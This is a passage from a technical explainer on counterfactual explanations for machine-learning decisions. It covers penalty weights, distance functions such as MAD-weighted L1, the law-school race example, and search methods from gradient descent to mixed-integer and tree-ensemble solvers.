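Too large a λ therefore tends to produce counterfactuals that reach the target but are further away than they need to be, and the output doesn't show this. A gradual increase in λ reduces the risk, because each search starts near its own minimum. Nocedal and Wright suggest multiplying the weight by 1.5 when the last minimisation took a lot of computation and by 10 when it took little. Goyens and Grapiglia minimise less accurately in the early rounds, relaxing the tolerance on the slope in proportion to the current miss. If the final tolerances are 0.05 on the miss and 0.01 on the slope, then at a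 point that still misses by 1, the slope only has to fall to 0.2 before the program moves on. They prove that this keeps the method's guarantees and report that it substantially reduced computation in their experiments.

Augmented Lagrangian methods don't need a huge weight. They add a term ν · (f(x′) − y′) to the penalised objective, and after each round they add 2λ · (f(x′) − y′) to ν. In the lender's case, with λ fixed at 9 and ν starting at 0, the first solution has a logit of −0.2, as before. The update sets ν to −3.6, and the next solution has a logit of −0.02. A second update sets ν to −3.96, which gives a logit of −0.002. The penalty method would need a λ of 999 to get that close.

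The new term works because ν converges to −4, which is the Lagrange multiplier with its sign reversed. Once ν has that value, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary for any positive λ. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* gives an even smaller example, which minimises ½(x₁² + x₂²) subject to x₁ = 1. If λ is now the multiplier and c is the penalty weight, the minimiser has x₁ = (c − λ)/(c + 1), which equals 1 at the correct multiplier of −1, whatever c is. The method can still get stuck in local minima, as it would on the score with the false peak, because the new term also has no slope there.

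### Weights on the other term

In the 2017 objective, λ multiplies the prediction loss. Many later papers and programs multiply the distance instead and often call that weight λ as well. Written with a separate symbol κ for the distance weight, their objective is

(f(x′) − y′)² + κ · d(x, x′).

When the weight κ is on the distance term, dividing the objective by κ gives the 2017 form with λ = 1/κ. The solutions are the same, but κ has to be lowered until the target is met, because raising it pulls the solution back towards the original input.

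Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods from the company Seldon, uses the distance weight κ. According to Seldon's documentation page for the method, *CF*, the program first sweeps κ over a broad range, for example from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰, to find bounds between which counterfactuals exist. It then uses bisection, repeatedly testing a value between the bounds, to find the largest κ that still meets the tolerance, which corresponds to the smallest λ that works. If every search finds its global minimum, this λ also gives the nearest solution, because the distance never decreases as λ rises.

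The page also writes the problem as a minimum over x′ of a maximum over the weight, copying the form of the 2017 expression. This formula fails because the weight is on the distance, which makes the inner maximum infinite for every input except the original. The minimisation would therefore always return the original input instead of a counterfactual. The sweep and the bisection are still sound.

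By default, Alibi targets a probability of 1.0 with a tolerance of 0.05. It tries at most 10 values of κ, with up to 1,000 gradient steps each, and uses L1 distance. For the lender's applicant, the exact solution at κ = 0.1 has a probability of about 0.70. The lender would approve it, but Alibi would reject it because it isn't within 0.05 of 1. At κ = 0.01 the probability is about 0.92, which also fails, and at 0.001 it is about 0.97, which passes. Bisection between the last two values approaches 0.0038, where the probability is 0.95.

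By then the debt has fallen by 6.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 at the first value of κ and 2.5 at the threshold. Most of the extra distance comes from the default target. Seldon notes that users can lower the target to allow "a looser definition of a counterfactual instance".

Even within Alibi the conventions vary. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, the reference page for the same program, describes the initial weight of 0.1 as applying to the prediction part of the loss, which contradicts the formula on the method's own page. For a related Alibi method that uses typical examples of a class as guides, Seldon lists a constant c that does multiply the prediction loss. It starts at 10, and the program adjusts it at most 10 times.

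Pawelczyk and colleagues put the weight on the distance but write that it should "iteratively increase" until the score hits the target. Their algebra has a related slip. For a linear score and squared Euclidean distance, the solution in their form is

m(wwᵀ + κI)⁻¹w = mw / (κ + ‖w‖²),

where I is the identity matrix. They expand the inverse with a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, which has a factor of 1/κ in front. In the proof of their first lemma they leave that factor out and get κmw/(κ + ‖w‖²). They then solve for the weight at which the score equals the target, which gives an "optimal" κ of ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1).

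This formula divides by zero for the lender's model, where ‖w‖ is 1. It gives a negative number when ‖w‖ is smaller, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note. With the missing factor restored, there is no optimal value above zero. The change for the lender's model then has length 2/(1 + κ), which approaches the required 2 only as κ goes to 0. The mistaken formula gives 2κ/(1 + κ), which approaches 2 as κ grows, so it seems to support the advice to increase the weight.

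Despite this slip, Pawelczyk and colleagues arrive at the correct limit after substituting the supposed optimum. The limit is (m/‖w‖²)w, the projection formula from the lender's exact solution. The equivalences they derive between counterfactual searches and attacks on classifiers also hold in this limit, but not at the finite weight they name.

Research on such attacks used a similar search over a constant before 2017. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), put a constant c on the size of the change to an image and chose it by line search. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), put c on the loss and used binary search to find the smallest value that changed the class. Their loss is a hinge, so a finite c is enough. For a linear score with two classes and squared Euclidean distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues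 calculate that the attack changes the input by c · w. The lender's applicant would reach the boundary at c = 2, which is half the earlier threshold of 4 because the loss falls by 2 for each unit of logit. Beyond the boundary the loss is flat, so the formula no longer holds and a larger c moves the solution no further.

### Keeping the weight fixed

Many programs have no loop that raises λ. The Python library mlxtend offers a function for the 2017 method with a default λ of 0.1 and leaves any increase to the user. mlxtend's *create_counterfactual* demonstrates the function on the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. The aim is to change a flower of one species so that a classifier assigns it to another with a probability of 1. At λ = 1, the result has the wanted class, but with a probability of only 0.687.

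The same page then shows how to write the loop by hand, using only two of the four measurements. The example raises λ from 0 in steps of 0.1 and stops at 1.1, where the prediction is 0.296 from the target, within the tolerance of 0.3. Fixed steps work here because a λ near 1 is enough. Reaching the loop's upper limit of 10,000 this way would take 100,000 minimisations, but only a handful if λ grew tenfold each time.

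Another library, rocelib, has a class named "Wachter" that fixes the distance weight at 0.1 and uses cross-entropy. It stops as soon as the input crosses the threshold, so it returns the first valid point on the search path rather than the minimum of the objective. The code also adds the prediction loss once for every feature before it sums the terms, so a model with 20 features gets ten times the effective λ of a model with two at the same setting. If the search runs out of time, after 30 seconds by default, the program prints "Failed!" and returns the point it reached, although it is documented as returning the original input.

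Kinjo gives three good reasons to keep the weight fixed. A fixed weight also takes less computation, since Alibi's defaults allow ten times as many gradient steps as a search at a single weight. But cases differ in the weight they need. Suppose a lender uses squared error on the logit and squared Euclidean distance, and aims for a logit of 1 to leave a margin above the approval threshold. An applicant who starts at a logit of −a ends at 1 − (1 + a)/(1 + λ), which is an approval only if the weight λ is at least a. With λ fixed at 2, everyone who starts below −2 receives an invalid counterfactual, and these are the applicants furthest from approval. Someone who starts at −0.1 gets a valid counterfactual, but it requires a change of 0.73 units when 0.1 would reverse the decision. Adapting λ to each applicant solves both problems.

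A different loss and distance can make a fixed weight much more reliable. With a hinge at the threshold and unsquared Euclidean distance, each unit of movement towards the boundary adds 1 to the distance term and takes λ off the penalty, however far away the applicant is. Any fixed λ above 1 therefore brings every applicant of this lender exactly to the boundary. This depends on the logit having the same slope everywhere. Where a neural network's logit rises by only 0.1 per unit, λ would have to exceed 10, and where the logit is flat, no weight is large enough.

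Few studies measure how much a fixed weight reduces validity. Kinjo comes closest, testing how the posterior changes with the weight on the loss, using simulated data and five original inputs. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, the average share of posterior draws that reached the target rose from about 0.09 to 0.68. Because these draws scatter around the minimum, an optimiser with a fixed weight would do better than these figures suggest. The average loss at the most probable point fell from 8.24 at a weight of 0 to 0.045 at a weight of 1 and stayed near zero after that. On this problem, a fixed weight of 1 would have reduced validity little, but Kinjo could tell only by trying several weights.

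## Choosing the distance function

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance function, so the same applicant can get different advice under different distances. The lender's applicant at (0, 1) needs a change that adds 2 to the logit. The table shows the nearest approved point under four common distances.

| Distance | What it measures | Nearest approved point (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
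| Squared Euclidean (squared L2) | Sum of the squared changes | (1.2, −0.6) |
| L1, or Manhattan | Sum of the absolute changes | (0, −1.5) |
| L∞ | Largest single change | (1.43, −0.43) |
| L0 | Number of features changed | (0, −1.5), (3.33, 1) and many others |

Minimising L1 distance changes debt alone, by 2.5 standard deviations, because a unit of debt moves the logit more than a unit of income does (0.8 against 0.6). Every unit of change adds the same L1 distance, so shifting any of the change from debt to income would increase the total. Under squared Euclidean distance, later units add more than earlier ones; the first unit of change in a feature adds 1 and the second adds 3. Once debt has fallen some way, a small rise in income adds less distance than a further fall in debt for the same change in the logit, so the solution uses both.

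A sparse counterfactual, which changes few features, is easier to put into a sentence. With a linear score, minimising L1 distance requires changing only one feature, unless that feature reaches a limit. If debt could fall no lower than −0.5, the cut would supply 1.2 of the required 2, and income would have to rise by 1.33 to supply the rest. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), researchers on counterfactual explanations have explored L1 more than any other distance.

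L0 measures sparsity directly but ignores the size of a change, so a debt cut of 25 standard deviations counts the same as one of 2.5. It also gives a gradient search no useful gradient, because the count jumps as soon as a feature changes and then stays constant. Mothilal and colleagues therefore leave it out of their objective. After the search, their program undoes small changes to continuous features, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual keeps its class. This would not help the applicant at (1.2, −0.6), where undoing either change leads to refusal again.

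*GeCo* (2021) instead uses a weighted sum of L0, L1 and L∞, which lets the user limit the number of changes, their average size and their maximum size. Adding a penalty for each changed feature to Euclidean distance has a similar effect. If the lender's program added more than 2.25 per changed feature to the squared distance, the debt-only counterfactual would become the nearest.

### Dividing by the median absolute deviation

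The lender's features are already on a common scale. With raw data, a sum that counts one pound of income the same as one year of age depends on the units. Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where k runs over the features. Suppose five people earn £18,000, £22,000, £25,000, £30,000 and £40,000. The median is £25,000. The distances from it are £7,000, £3,000, £0, £5,000 and £15,000, and their median, the MAD, is £5,000. A rise of £10,000 therefore counts as 2.

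If the highest earner made £200,000 instead, the MAD would still be £5,000. The standard deviation would jump from about £7,600 to £71,000, so a rise of £10,000 would count as 0.14 standard deviations instead of 1.3. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly for this resistance to outliers. They also wanted a counterfactual to count as close even if it makes a large change to a feature that varies a lot in the data. They call the formula a sensible first choice, to be refined for the person and the task.

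The choice of scale can reverse the advice, because L1 puts the whole change into whichever feature adds the least distance. Suppose the lender's incomes follow a bell curve, which has a MAD of about 0.67 standard deviations, while most customers have similar debts but a few have enormous ones, so that the MAD of debt is only 0.4 standard deviations. Cutting debt alone then gives a distance of 2.5/0.4 = 6.25, while raising income alone gives 3.33/0.67, or about 5. The nearest counterfactual now has a much higher income and the same debt.

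### The law-school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues compared three distance functions on their neural network, which has two hidden layers of 20 units and predicts law students' first-year grades. Its three inputs are the student's earlier grade average, score on the LSAT (the law-school entrance exam) and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The target is 0, the average predicted score.

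When race could take any value, squared Euclidean distance on the raw features produced counterfactuals with race values such as 0.9 and −1.0, which are meaningless because race was coded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues then ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. The table lists the grade average, LSAT score and race for each of these results, in that order.

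| Predicted score | Original input | Unscaled Euclidean | Scaled Euclidean | MAD-weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

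American grade averages normally run from 0 to 4, so −1.6 and 8.4 are impossible. Without scaling, one grade point adds no more to the distance than one LSAT point, so the search mostly changes grades. Scaling keeps the grade average within 0.2 of its original value. MAD-weighted L1 doesn't change it at all, so the explanation for each white student mentions only an LSAT score. The two black students' counterfactuals also change race. Race can switch only once, and that isn't enough to bring them up to the average, so their LSAT scores must also rise.

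The printed formula for the scaled Euclidean distance divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation. It would have to divide by the variance to remove the units. Under the printed formula, the same change in grades would count 25 times as much if grades were recorded on a 100-point scale instead of a 4-point one.

The results suggest that the experiment itself used the variance. For the last student, scaling changed the rise in grades from 5.7 points to 0.2 and the rise in LSAT score from 2.3 points to 15.8. If the score is roughly linear, the divisor for the LSAT must have been about 200 times the divisor for grades. That is too large to be a ratio of standard deviations, because the five students' LSAT scores are only about 22 times as spread out as their grades. If it is a ratio of variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 14, which is plausible.

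Wachter and colleagues also trained a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They searched for counterfactuals with a risk score of 0.5, using MAD-weighted L1 distance and keeping every feature within the range of the training data. For two of the three women they list, the explanation changed only the insulin level, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For the third, it changed glucose concentration to 158.3 and insulin level to 160.5. All three counterfactuals scored 0.51. The explanations are short, but they give only the new values, so a reader can't tell how large the changes are.

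### What a change of race shows

Under all three distances, the counterfactuals for both black law students change their race to white. Assuming the search found the nearest point, this is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. If the change had made no difference to the score, leaving race unchanged would have given a nearer point with the same score. Wachter and colleagues add that such dependence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because there may be a justification for using the attribute.

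Wachter et al. warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, and their own figures support this. For the three white students, the predicted score changes by about 0.034 per LSAT point under MAD-weighted L1, so the network is close to linear here. At that rate, the higher LSAT scores in the two black students' counterfactuals account for only 0.19 and 0.25 of the 0.77 and 0.83 they needed to reach the average. The change of race supplied the other 0.58 in both cases, equivalent to about 17 LSAT points. Subtracting 0.58 from the first two white students' predicted scores, 0.17 and 0.54, would put both below average, but their explanations mention only the LSAT.

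The same figures show that the explanations nearly failed to reveal the bias. The student who scored 0.54 could have reached the target by changing race and raising the LSAT score by about one point. The search instead lowered the LSAT score by 15.6 points, so the distance function must have counted a change of race as more than about 14 LSAT points. For the black students, changing race reduced the LSAT increase needed by 17 points. If it had reduced it by only 14, their nearest counterfactuals would have raised the LSAT score and changed nothing else, and none of the five explanations would have mentioned race.

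Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gives a similar warning about the 2017 experiment, which Russell co-authored. Only 6% of the people in the data identified as black, so the distance function heavily penalised changes of race. Russell explained the predictions for the same five students again, using logistic regression and a method that returns several counterfactuals per person. This time, the first two white students each received a counterfactual that changed only their race. Wachter and colleagues recommend using large-scale statistical analysis, rather than explanations of individual decisions, to uncover systematic bias.

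### When the MAD is zero

The MAD of a yes-or-no feature is always 0, as Russell points out. In the law-school data, the median of race is 0 and 94% of people have that value, so the median distance from it is also 0. Dividing by this MAD would make the distance infinite for any change in the feature. Wachter and colleagues must have used another number for race in their 2017 experiment, since its counterfactuals change race, but they do not state which. A numerical feature has the same problem if more than half of people share one value, as they might for the number of missed payments.

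For yes-or-no features, Russell replaces the MAD with the standard deviation times a constant that puts it on the same scale. For normally distributed data that constant is 0.67, the 75th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Russell defines it correctly but gives its value as 1.48, which is the reciprocal. The standard deviation of race in the law-school data is about 0.24, so a program that used 1.48 would add 2.8 to the distance for a change of race, instead of the intended 6.2. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) accepts the inverse standard deviation as a sensible weight for one of the model types it covers.

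The DiCE library applies the median absolute deviation (MAD) only to continuous features. If one of those has a MAD of 0, DiCE "returns a practical value instead", according to its documentation. If users can supply only the range of each feature because the data are private, DiCE assumes a MAD of 1 for every feature by default, which reduces the weighted distance to plain L1.

### Categories and special codes

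Categories such as occupation have no numerical differences to measure. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1. They considered using how common each category is, but a common category is not necessarily easy to move into, since a degree is hard to obtain however many people have one. Seldon's Alibi library can instead infer the distance between two categories from the other features, so two occupations are close if the people in them are otherwise alike. This is better than treating all occupations as equally different, but a nurse and a doctor may have similar records even though neither could easily take the other's job. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) has a separate formula for ordered categories, such as levels of education, where some steps are longer than others.

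Data with both categorical and continuous features also need a rule for combining the two kinds of change. A commonly used set of German credit records has 15 categorical features and 5 continuous ones. If a program averages the changes within each kind and adds the two averages, changing one category adds 1/15 to the distance, while moving a continuous feature by one MAD adds 1/5. *CERTIFAI* (2019) weights the two parts by the share of features of each kind, which gives every feature equal influence when both parts are averages. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, applies the same weights to Euclidean distance and a count of changed categories.

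Many programs use a variant of Gower's distance, which scales the difference in each feature to between 0 and 1. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) lists these variants among the common choices for mixed data. Differences in numerical features are usually divided by the feature's range, which is even more sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. In the example of five incomes, a rise of £10,000 is 0.45 of the range if the highest income is £40,000 but 0.05 if it is £200,000.

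Some columns mix numbers with codes. Russell uses data from the credit-scoring company FICO in which the column for months since a person's last missed payment can contain a number such as 7 or 8, or a code such as −7 for "condition not met" or −8 for "no usable" records. An ordinary distance would treat −7 and −8 as one month apart. Russell therefore separates the codes from the numbers and excludes the codes when calculating the MAD.

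The separation matters for one applicant whose external risk estimate was missing and therefore coded as −9. The explanation said that an estimate of 72 would have changed the result from "bad" to "good". If −9 were treated as an ordinary number, this would be a rise of 81 points. Russell's distance function adds a penalty for changing a value from "missing" but no further penalty if the new value is the median, so filling in a typical estimate counts as a single change.

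The Euclidean distance between two images' pixels is a poor measure of how alike they look. *CERTIFAI* uses a structural similarity score instead.

### Features that vary together

All these distances add up a separate term for each feature. *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool for finding changes that would reverse a decision, defines its distance this way. Such a sum is simple to calculate, but it ignores correlations between features. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual in which someone gains a higher degree and becomes younger. Each change might be small on its own scale, but the combination is absurd.

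Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption of independence for checking a record for mistakes. Mistyping a person's income doesn't cause a clerk to mistype their debt, so it is reasonable to treat errors as independent. They add that the Laplace distribution, which corresponds to L1 distance, is a sensible model of such errors. This defence doesn't apply to someone who wants to change their circumstances, because one change may cause another.

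Mahalanobis distance measures changes relative to how features vary together in the data. Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.5 among the lender's customers, because people who earn more also borrow more. Raising income while cutting debt then goes against this pattern. The nearest approved point moves from (1.2, −0.6) to about (0.77, −0.92), with less extra income and a larger cut in debt. The correlation describes differences between customers, so it doesn't establish what would happen to one customer's debt after a pay rise.

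### Costs that differ between people

Dividing by the MAD has a similar limitation, since the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, not how easily one person can change. In the census income example in DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, the default weights make working hours about three times as hard to change as age. The documentation acknowledges that this "may sound odd, since a person cannot change their age", and explains that ages vary more than working hours.

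Users can set their own weights, but equal weights did not solve the problem in that example. Most of the counterfactuals then pushed age and working hours to the ends of their ranges (17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours a week). If nobody can change a feature, holding it fixed is safer than looking for a high enough weight.

Distance is still somewhat related to what people are willing to do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study with human participants in which distance correlated moderately with willingness to act. In the paper's own experiment, 14 AI models played rejected loan applicants and rated proposed changes from 1 to 7. Shorter distances went with greater willingness for every model, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. The human result is more relevant because a model that rates a plan doesn't have to carry it out, and the wide range suggests that the result depends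 heavily on the model used. Even with a moderate correlation, people could still refuse many changes that cover a short distance.

Distance can fail to match the difficulty of a change, partly because an absolute difference ignores direction. Losing income is easier than gaining it, but a loss and a gain of the same size count as the same distance. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) therefore gives each feature separate weights for increases and decreases.

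The same change can also be harder for one person than for another with an identical record. Under L1, the lender's applicant can cut debt by 2.5 standard deviations or raise income by 3.33. Cutting debt is better if a unit of either change is equally hard, but raising income is better if a unit of debt reduction is more than a third harder, perhaps because the applicant has no savings but could work longer hours. The lender's two features don't show which of these is true for a given applicant.

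One response is to ask people about their preferences. De Toni and Viappiani (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, present PEAR, a program that recommends recourse, the usual name for actions that would reverse an automated decision. PEAR starts with uncertain estimates of how hard different changes would be for a person. It shows the person a few possible plans, asks which they prefer and updates the estimates after each answer. It picks the questions expected to improve the final recommendation most, allowing for inconsistent answers. On real-world datasets, it found good plans after a handful of rounds.

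*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) builds an interface around this approach. The user first sees a plan that would reverse the decision, then states preferences about its features. In the guided version, users can comment only on features the algorithm has selected, which shortens the questioning but may exclude something they care about. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) makes recommendations while the costs are still uncertain. It keeps all the costs consistent with the user's answers so far and looks for a recommendation that accounts for all of them.

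*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) offers users several options without asking them any questions. Only one of the options has to be easy for the user. The method samples many plausible cost functions, which score how hard each change is for the user, and finds the easiest option under each. It chooses the set of options that minimises the average of those lowest scores.

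Suppose the lender thinks a unit of debt reduction is equally likely to cost an applicant 1 or 2, while a unit of additional income always costs 1. Offering only the debt cut costs 2.5 or 5, an average of 3.75. Adding the income option reduces the average to 2.92, because the applicant can raise their income at a cost of 3.33 when cutting debt would cost 5. The method still depends on someone choosing the distribution of costs from which the program samples.

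Personal weights also make results harder to compare. If one applicant rates every change twice as hard as another does, the same counterfactual is twice as far away for them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore searches using Euclidean distance with each person's own weights, but reports the distance with all weights set to 1. It separately counts how many people receive a plan that includes one of the changes they least wanted to make.

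## Carrying out the search for different models and features

Once the loss, penalty weight and distance are chosen, a program still has to find the minimum. The search method depends on the model and its features. A neural network provides gradients, a model behind a paid service may return only a class, and the score of a set of decision trees is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps.

### Gradient search

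Artelt and colleagues describe gradient methods as extremely popular for differentiable models. The simplest version changes each feature by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Many programs instead use Adam, which divides a running average of each feature's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. For the lender's applicant at (0, 1), the plain method changes income and debt in the ratio 3 to 4. The first Adam step changes both by the same amount, so a step size of 0.1 moves the applicant to (0.1, 0.9). This rescaling keeps the search moving where a sigmoid is nearly flat and plain steps would be tiny. It doesn't change where the minima are, so the search can still end in a local minimum.

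Most searches also have to keep features within limits. A program can do this by clipping, which moves any value outside the range seen in the data to the nearest end of that range. Suppose none of the lender's customers has a debt below −0.5. The nearest approved point without limits, (1.2, −0.6), is then out of range. If the program clipped only at the end of the search, it would return (1.2, −0.5), where the logit is −0.08 and the lender refuses. If it clips after every step, the search keeps raising income to compensate and, with a large λ, ends very close to (1.33, −0.5), which is on the boundary.

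For a feature that nobody can change, the program sets the gradient to zero so that the search leaves its value alone. If a feature can change in only one direction, such as age, the program must clip it at its original value whenever the search moves it the wrong way. Freezing a feature usually makes the counterfactual more distant from the original input.

With L1 distance, as Russell points out, sparse solutions lie where the slope of the objective jumps, because the distance grows in both directions from an unchanged value. Ordinary gradient methods step back and forth across such a point and leave small changes in features that should not change. Proximal gradient methods avoid this by handling the loss and the distance in two separate steps each round.

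1. Move each feature along the gradient of the weighted prediction loss alone, with step size η.
2. Shrink each feature's total change u towards zero by η, and set it to exactly zero if it was smaller than η. In symbols, u becomes sign(u) · max(|u| − η, 0).

With λ = 1, η = 0.1 and squared error on the logit, the first step raises the applicant's income by 0.24 and cuts debt by 0.32, and the shrinking reduces these changes to 0.14 and 0.22. Income keeps rising for about ten rounds, until it is 0.54 above its original value. By then the logit is about −0.8, and the gradient of the loss with respect to income is too small to offset the shrinking. The income change then falls back to exactly zero, leaving only a cut in debt.

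The number of features an explanation changes depends heavily on whether the search sets small changes to exactly zero. Ignatiev and colleagues ran mlxtend's version of the 2017 method on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. It changed about 20 features on average, even though it minimises an L1 distance. DiCE, which undoes small changes after its search, changed about two. The mlxtend search starts from a random data row that already has the wanted class, so most features start out different from the original input, and the search apparently leaves many small differences.

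### Models that only answer queries

If a program has access to the model's score but not its internals, it can estimate the gradient. It raises and lowers each feature by a small amount h and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. This takes two queries per feature per step, so a search with 20 features and 1,000 steps needs 40,000 queries. The estimate is useless if the model returns only a class or consists of decision trees, because a small change in a feature then almost never affects the output.

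Growing Spheres needs only the class the model predicts. It samples random points in a small ball around the original input and, if any have a different class, shrinks the ball until none do. It then samples layer after layer further out until it finds a point of another class, and undoes as many of that point's changes as it can while keeping the new class. By default it samples 2,000 points per layer. With layers 0.1 wide, the search for the lender's applicant, who is 2 units from the boundary, would take about 40,000 queries. The search also becomes less accurate as features are added, because only a tiny share of a thin layer then lies beyond the boundary, so random points tend to miss it and the search continues too far out.

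Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each generation it discards the ones with the worst loss and distance, then makes new ones by mixing the features of the remaining candidates and altering a few at random. It doesn't require a gradient and can change a feature from one category to another. Artelt and colleagues call it the most popular choice for categorical data.

*ACE* aims to use as few queries as possible, for instance because a model's owner charges for each one. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers so far. This statistical model estimates the score at untried inputs and how uncertain each estimate is. ACE then queries the input with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which that input would lower the best objective found so far. Promising estimates and high uncertainty both raise the expected improvement, so the search covers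 both good areas and unexplored ones. Meanwhile, λ rises as in the penalty loop.

In a test with two features and crescent-shaped classes, ACE found a counterfactual at a distance of 0.68 using 14 queries. Growing Spheres found a closer one, at 0.59, but used 501 queries. The difference in queries was much larger on real data. In repeated runs on two fixed inputs from each of eight datasets, ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries and always found a valid counterfactual. On the four datasets with only numerical features, Growing Spheres averaged between about 3,000 and 139,000 queries.

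Growing Spheres found the nearer counterfactual for all eight inputs from those four datasets, sometimes by a wide margin (5.5 against 34 for one diabetes case). But these distances are in raw units, so features with large values dominate them. In another test, with 100 different inputs per dataset and distances measured in standard deviations, ACE's counterfactuals were nearer on three of the four datasets.

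Both of the other kinds of search performed poorly on some categorical data. MOC, an evolutionary method, found no valid counterfactual on a dataset of nursery-school applications. Growing Spheres succeeded in 11% of its runs on one tic-tac-toe position and failed every time on another after a million queries.

### Why categories break the search

Programs usually store a category as a set of yes-or-no columns, a format called one-hot encoding. Suppose the lender adds housing to its model, with one column for owning a home and one for living with family. To keep the example short, a renter has 0 in both. Owning adds 1 to the logit and living with family adds 0.5. The applicant at (0, 1) rents, so their logit is still −2.

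A gradient search treats all four columns as ordinary numbers. Under squared Euclidean distance, it moves towards an income of 0.53, a debt of 0.29, a value of 0.89 for owning a home and 0.44 for living with family. No real applicant could have the last two values, which must be 0 or 1. Rounding them makes the applicant a homeowner who does not live with family, but the logit is then −0.11 and the lender refuses the application.

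It is safer to run a separate search for each category, keeping the category fixed and varying only the numerical features. Changing one of the housing columns adds 1 to the squared distance. The total is 4 if the applicant still rents, 3.25 if they live with family and 2 if they own a home. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a homeowner with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2.

The 2017 law-school experiment handled race this way, which took only two runs per student. But each additional categorical variable multiplies the number of runs. Russell estimated that the FICO credit data would require about 4¹¹ runs, or roughly 4 million.

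Exact solvers can avoid most of these runs through branch and bound. In the housing example, the solver first allows fractions in the two columns and requires only that they add up to at most 1. The smallest squared distance is then 1.89, so no solution with whole categories can have a smaller one. The solver then splits the problem by whether owning is set to 1 or 0. With owning set to 1, the smallest total is 2. With owning set to 0, it is 3.2, even with a fraction allowed for living with family. Because 3.2 is more than 2, the solver can discard that branch without checking renting and living with family separately, which proves that 2 is the minimum. This saves little with three categories, but with many features one such bound can rule out millions of combinations.

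### Russell's mixed-integer encoding

Russell used this kind of solver for linear classifiers whose features mix numbers with codes, such as the months since a person's last missed payment in the FICO data. The encoding replaces each such feature with a number c, a yes-or-no variable d₀ that is 1 when the feature holds a number, and a yes-or-no variable for each code, d₁ to d_k. Four constraints tie them together. (The printed version mixes up some letters and signs, so this is a corrected form.)

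- d₀ + d₁ + … + d_k = 1
- c = F − l + u
- 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d₀
- 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d₀

L and U are the lowest and highest numbers allowed, F is a default value, and l and u are the amounts by which c falls below or rises above F. If the feature holds a number, d₀ is 1 and c can lie anywhere from L to U. If it holds a code, only one code can be switched on, and d₀ is 0, which forces l and u to 0 and c to F. The classifier then receives the constant F in place of the number, so within this feature only the code can affect the score.

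The default, F, also affects the distance. When the feature's original value is a number, Russell sets F to that number, so switching to a code doesn't also count as changing the number.

The rest of the problem has to be linear too. The score is already a weighted sum of the numbers and the yes-or-no variables. Russell requires the score to be on the right side of the threshold rather than exactly on it, because switching a code can make the score jump past the threshold. The L1 distance contains absolute values, which are not linear, but |x − c| can be replaced with g + h, where g ≥ x − c, h ≥ c − x and neither is negative. Minimising the sum makes one of them equal to the size of the change and the other 0.

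Without the constraint on the score, a linear objective would have a best solution in whole numbers even if the yes-or-no variables could take fractions. The constraint removes that guarantee, so the program has to restrict those variables to whole numbers and rely on branch and bound.

On the FICO data, the encoding turned 23 features into 56. One applicant had missed a payment three months earlier, and the model rated them "bad". The nearest counterfactual changed the months since the missed payment from 3 to the code for "condition not met", which here means no missed payments, and the months since the last credit inquiry from 0 to 14. The solver guarantees that no nearer counterfactual exists under the chosen distance. But the method works only for linear classifiers, because the score has to be a weighted sum.

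### Exact search in tree ensembles

MACE, which Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, extends exact search to other models. As Khouna, Emine and colleagues explain in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026), it translates the model, the distance and the limits on features into logical formulas, then solves a sequence of satisfiability problems. For each problem, a solver determines whether any input makes all the formulas true, and so whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. MACE then tries a smaller distance if one exists and a larger distance if not. If each result halves the range of possible distances, ten problems are enough to narrow a distance between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

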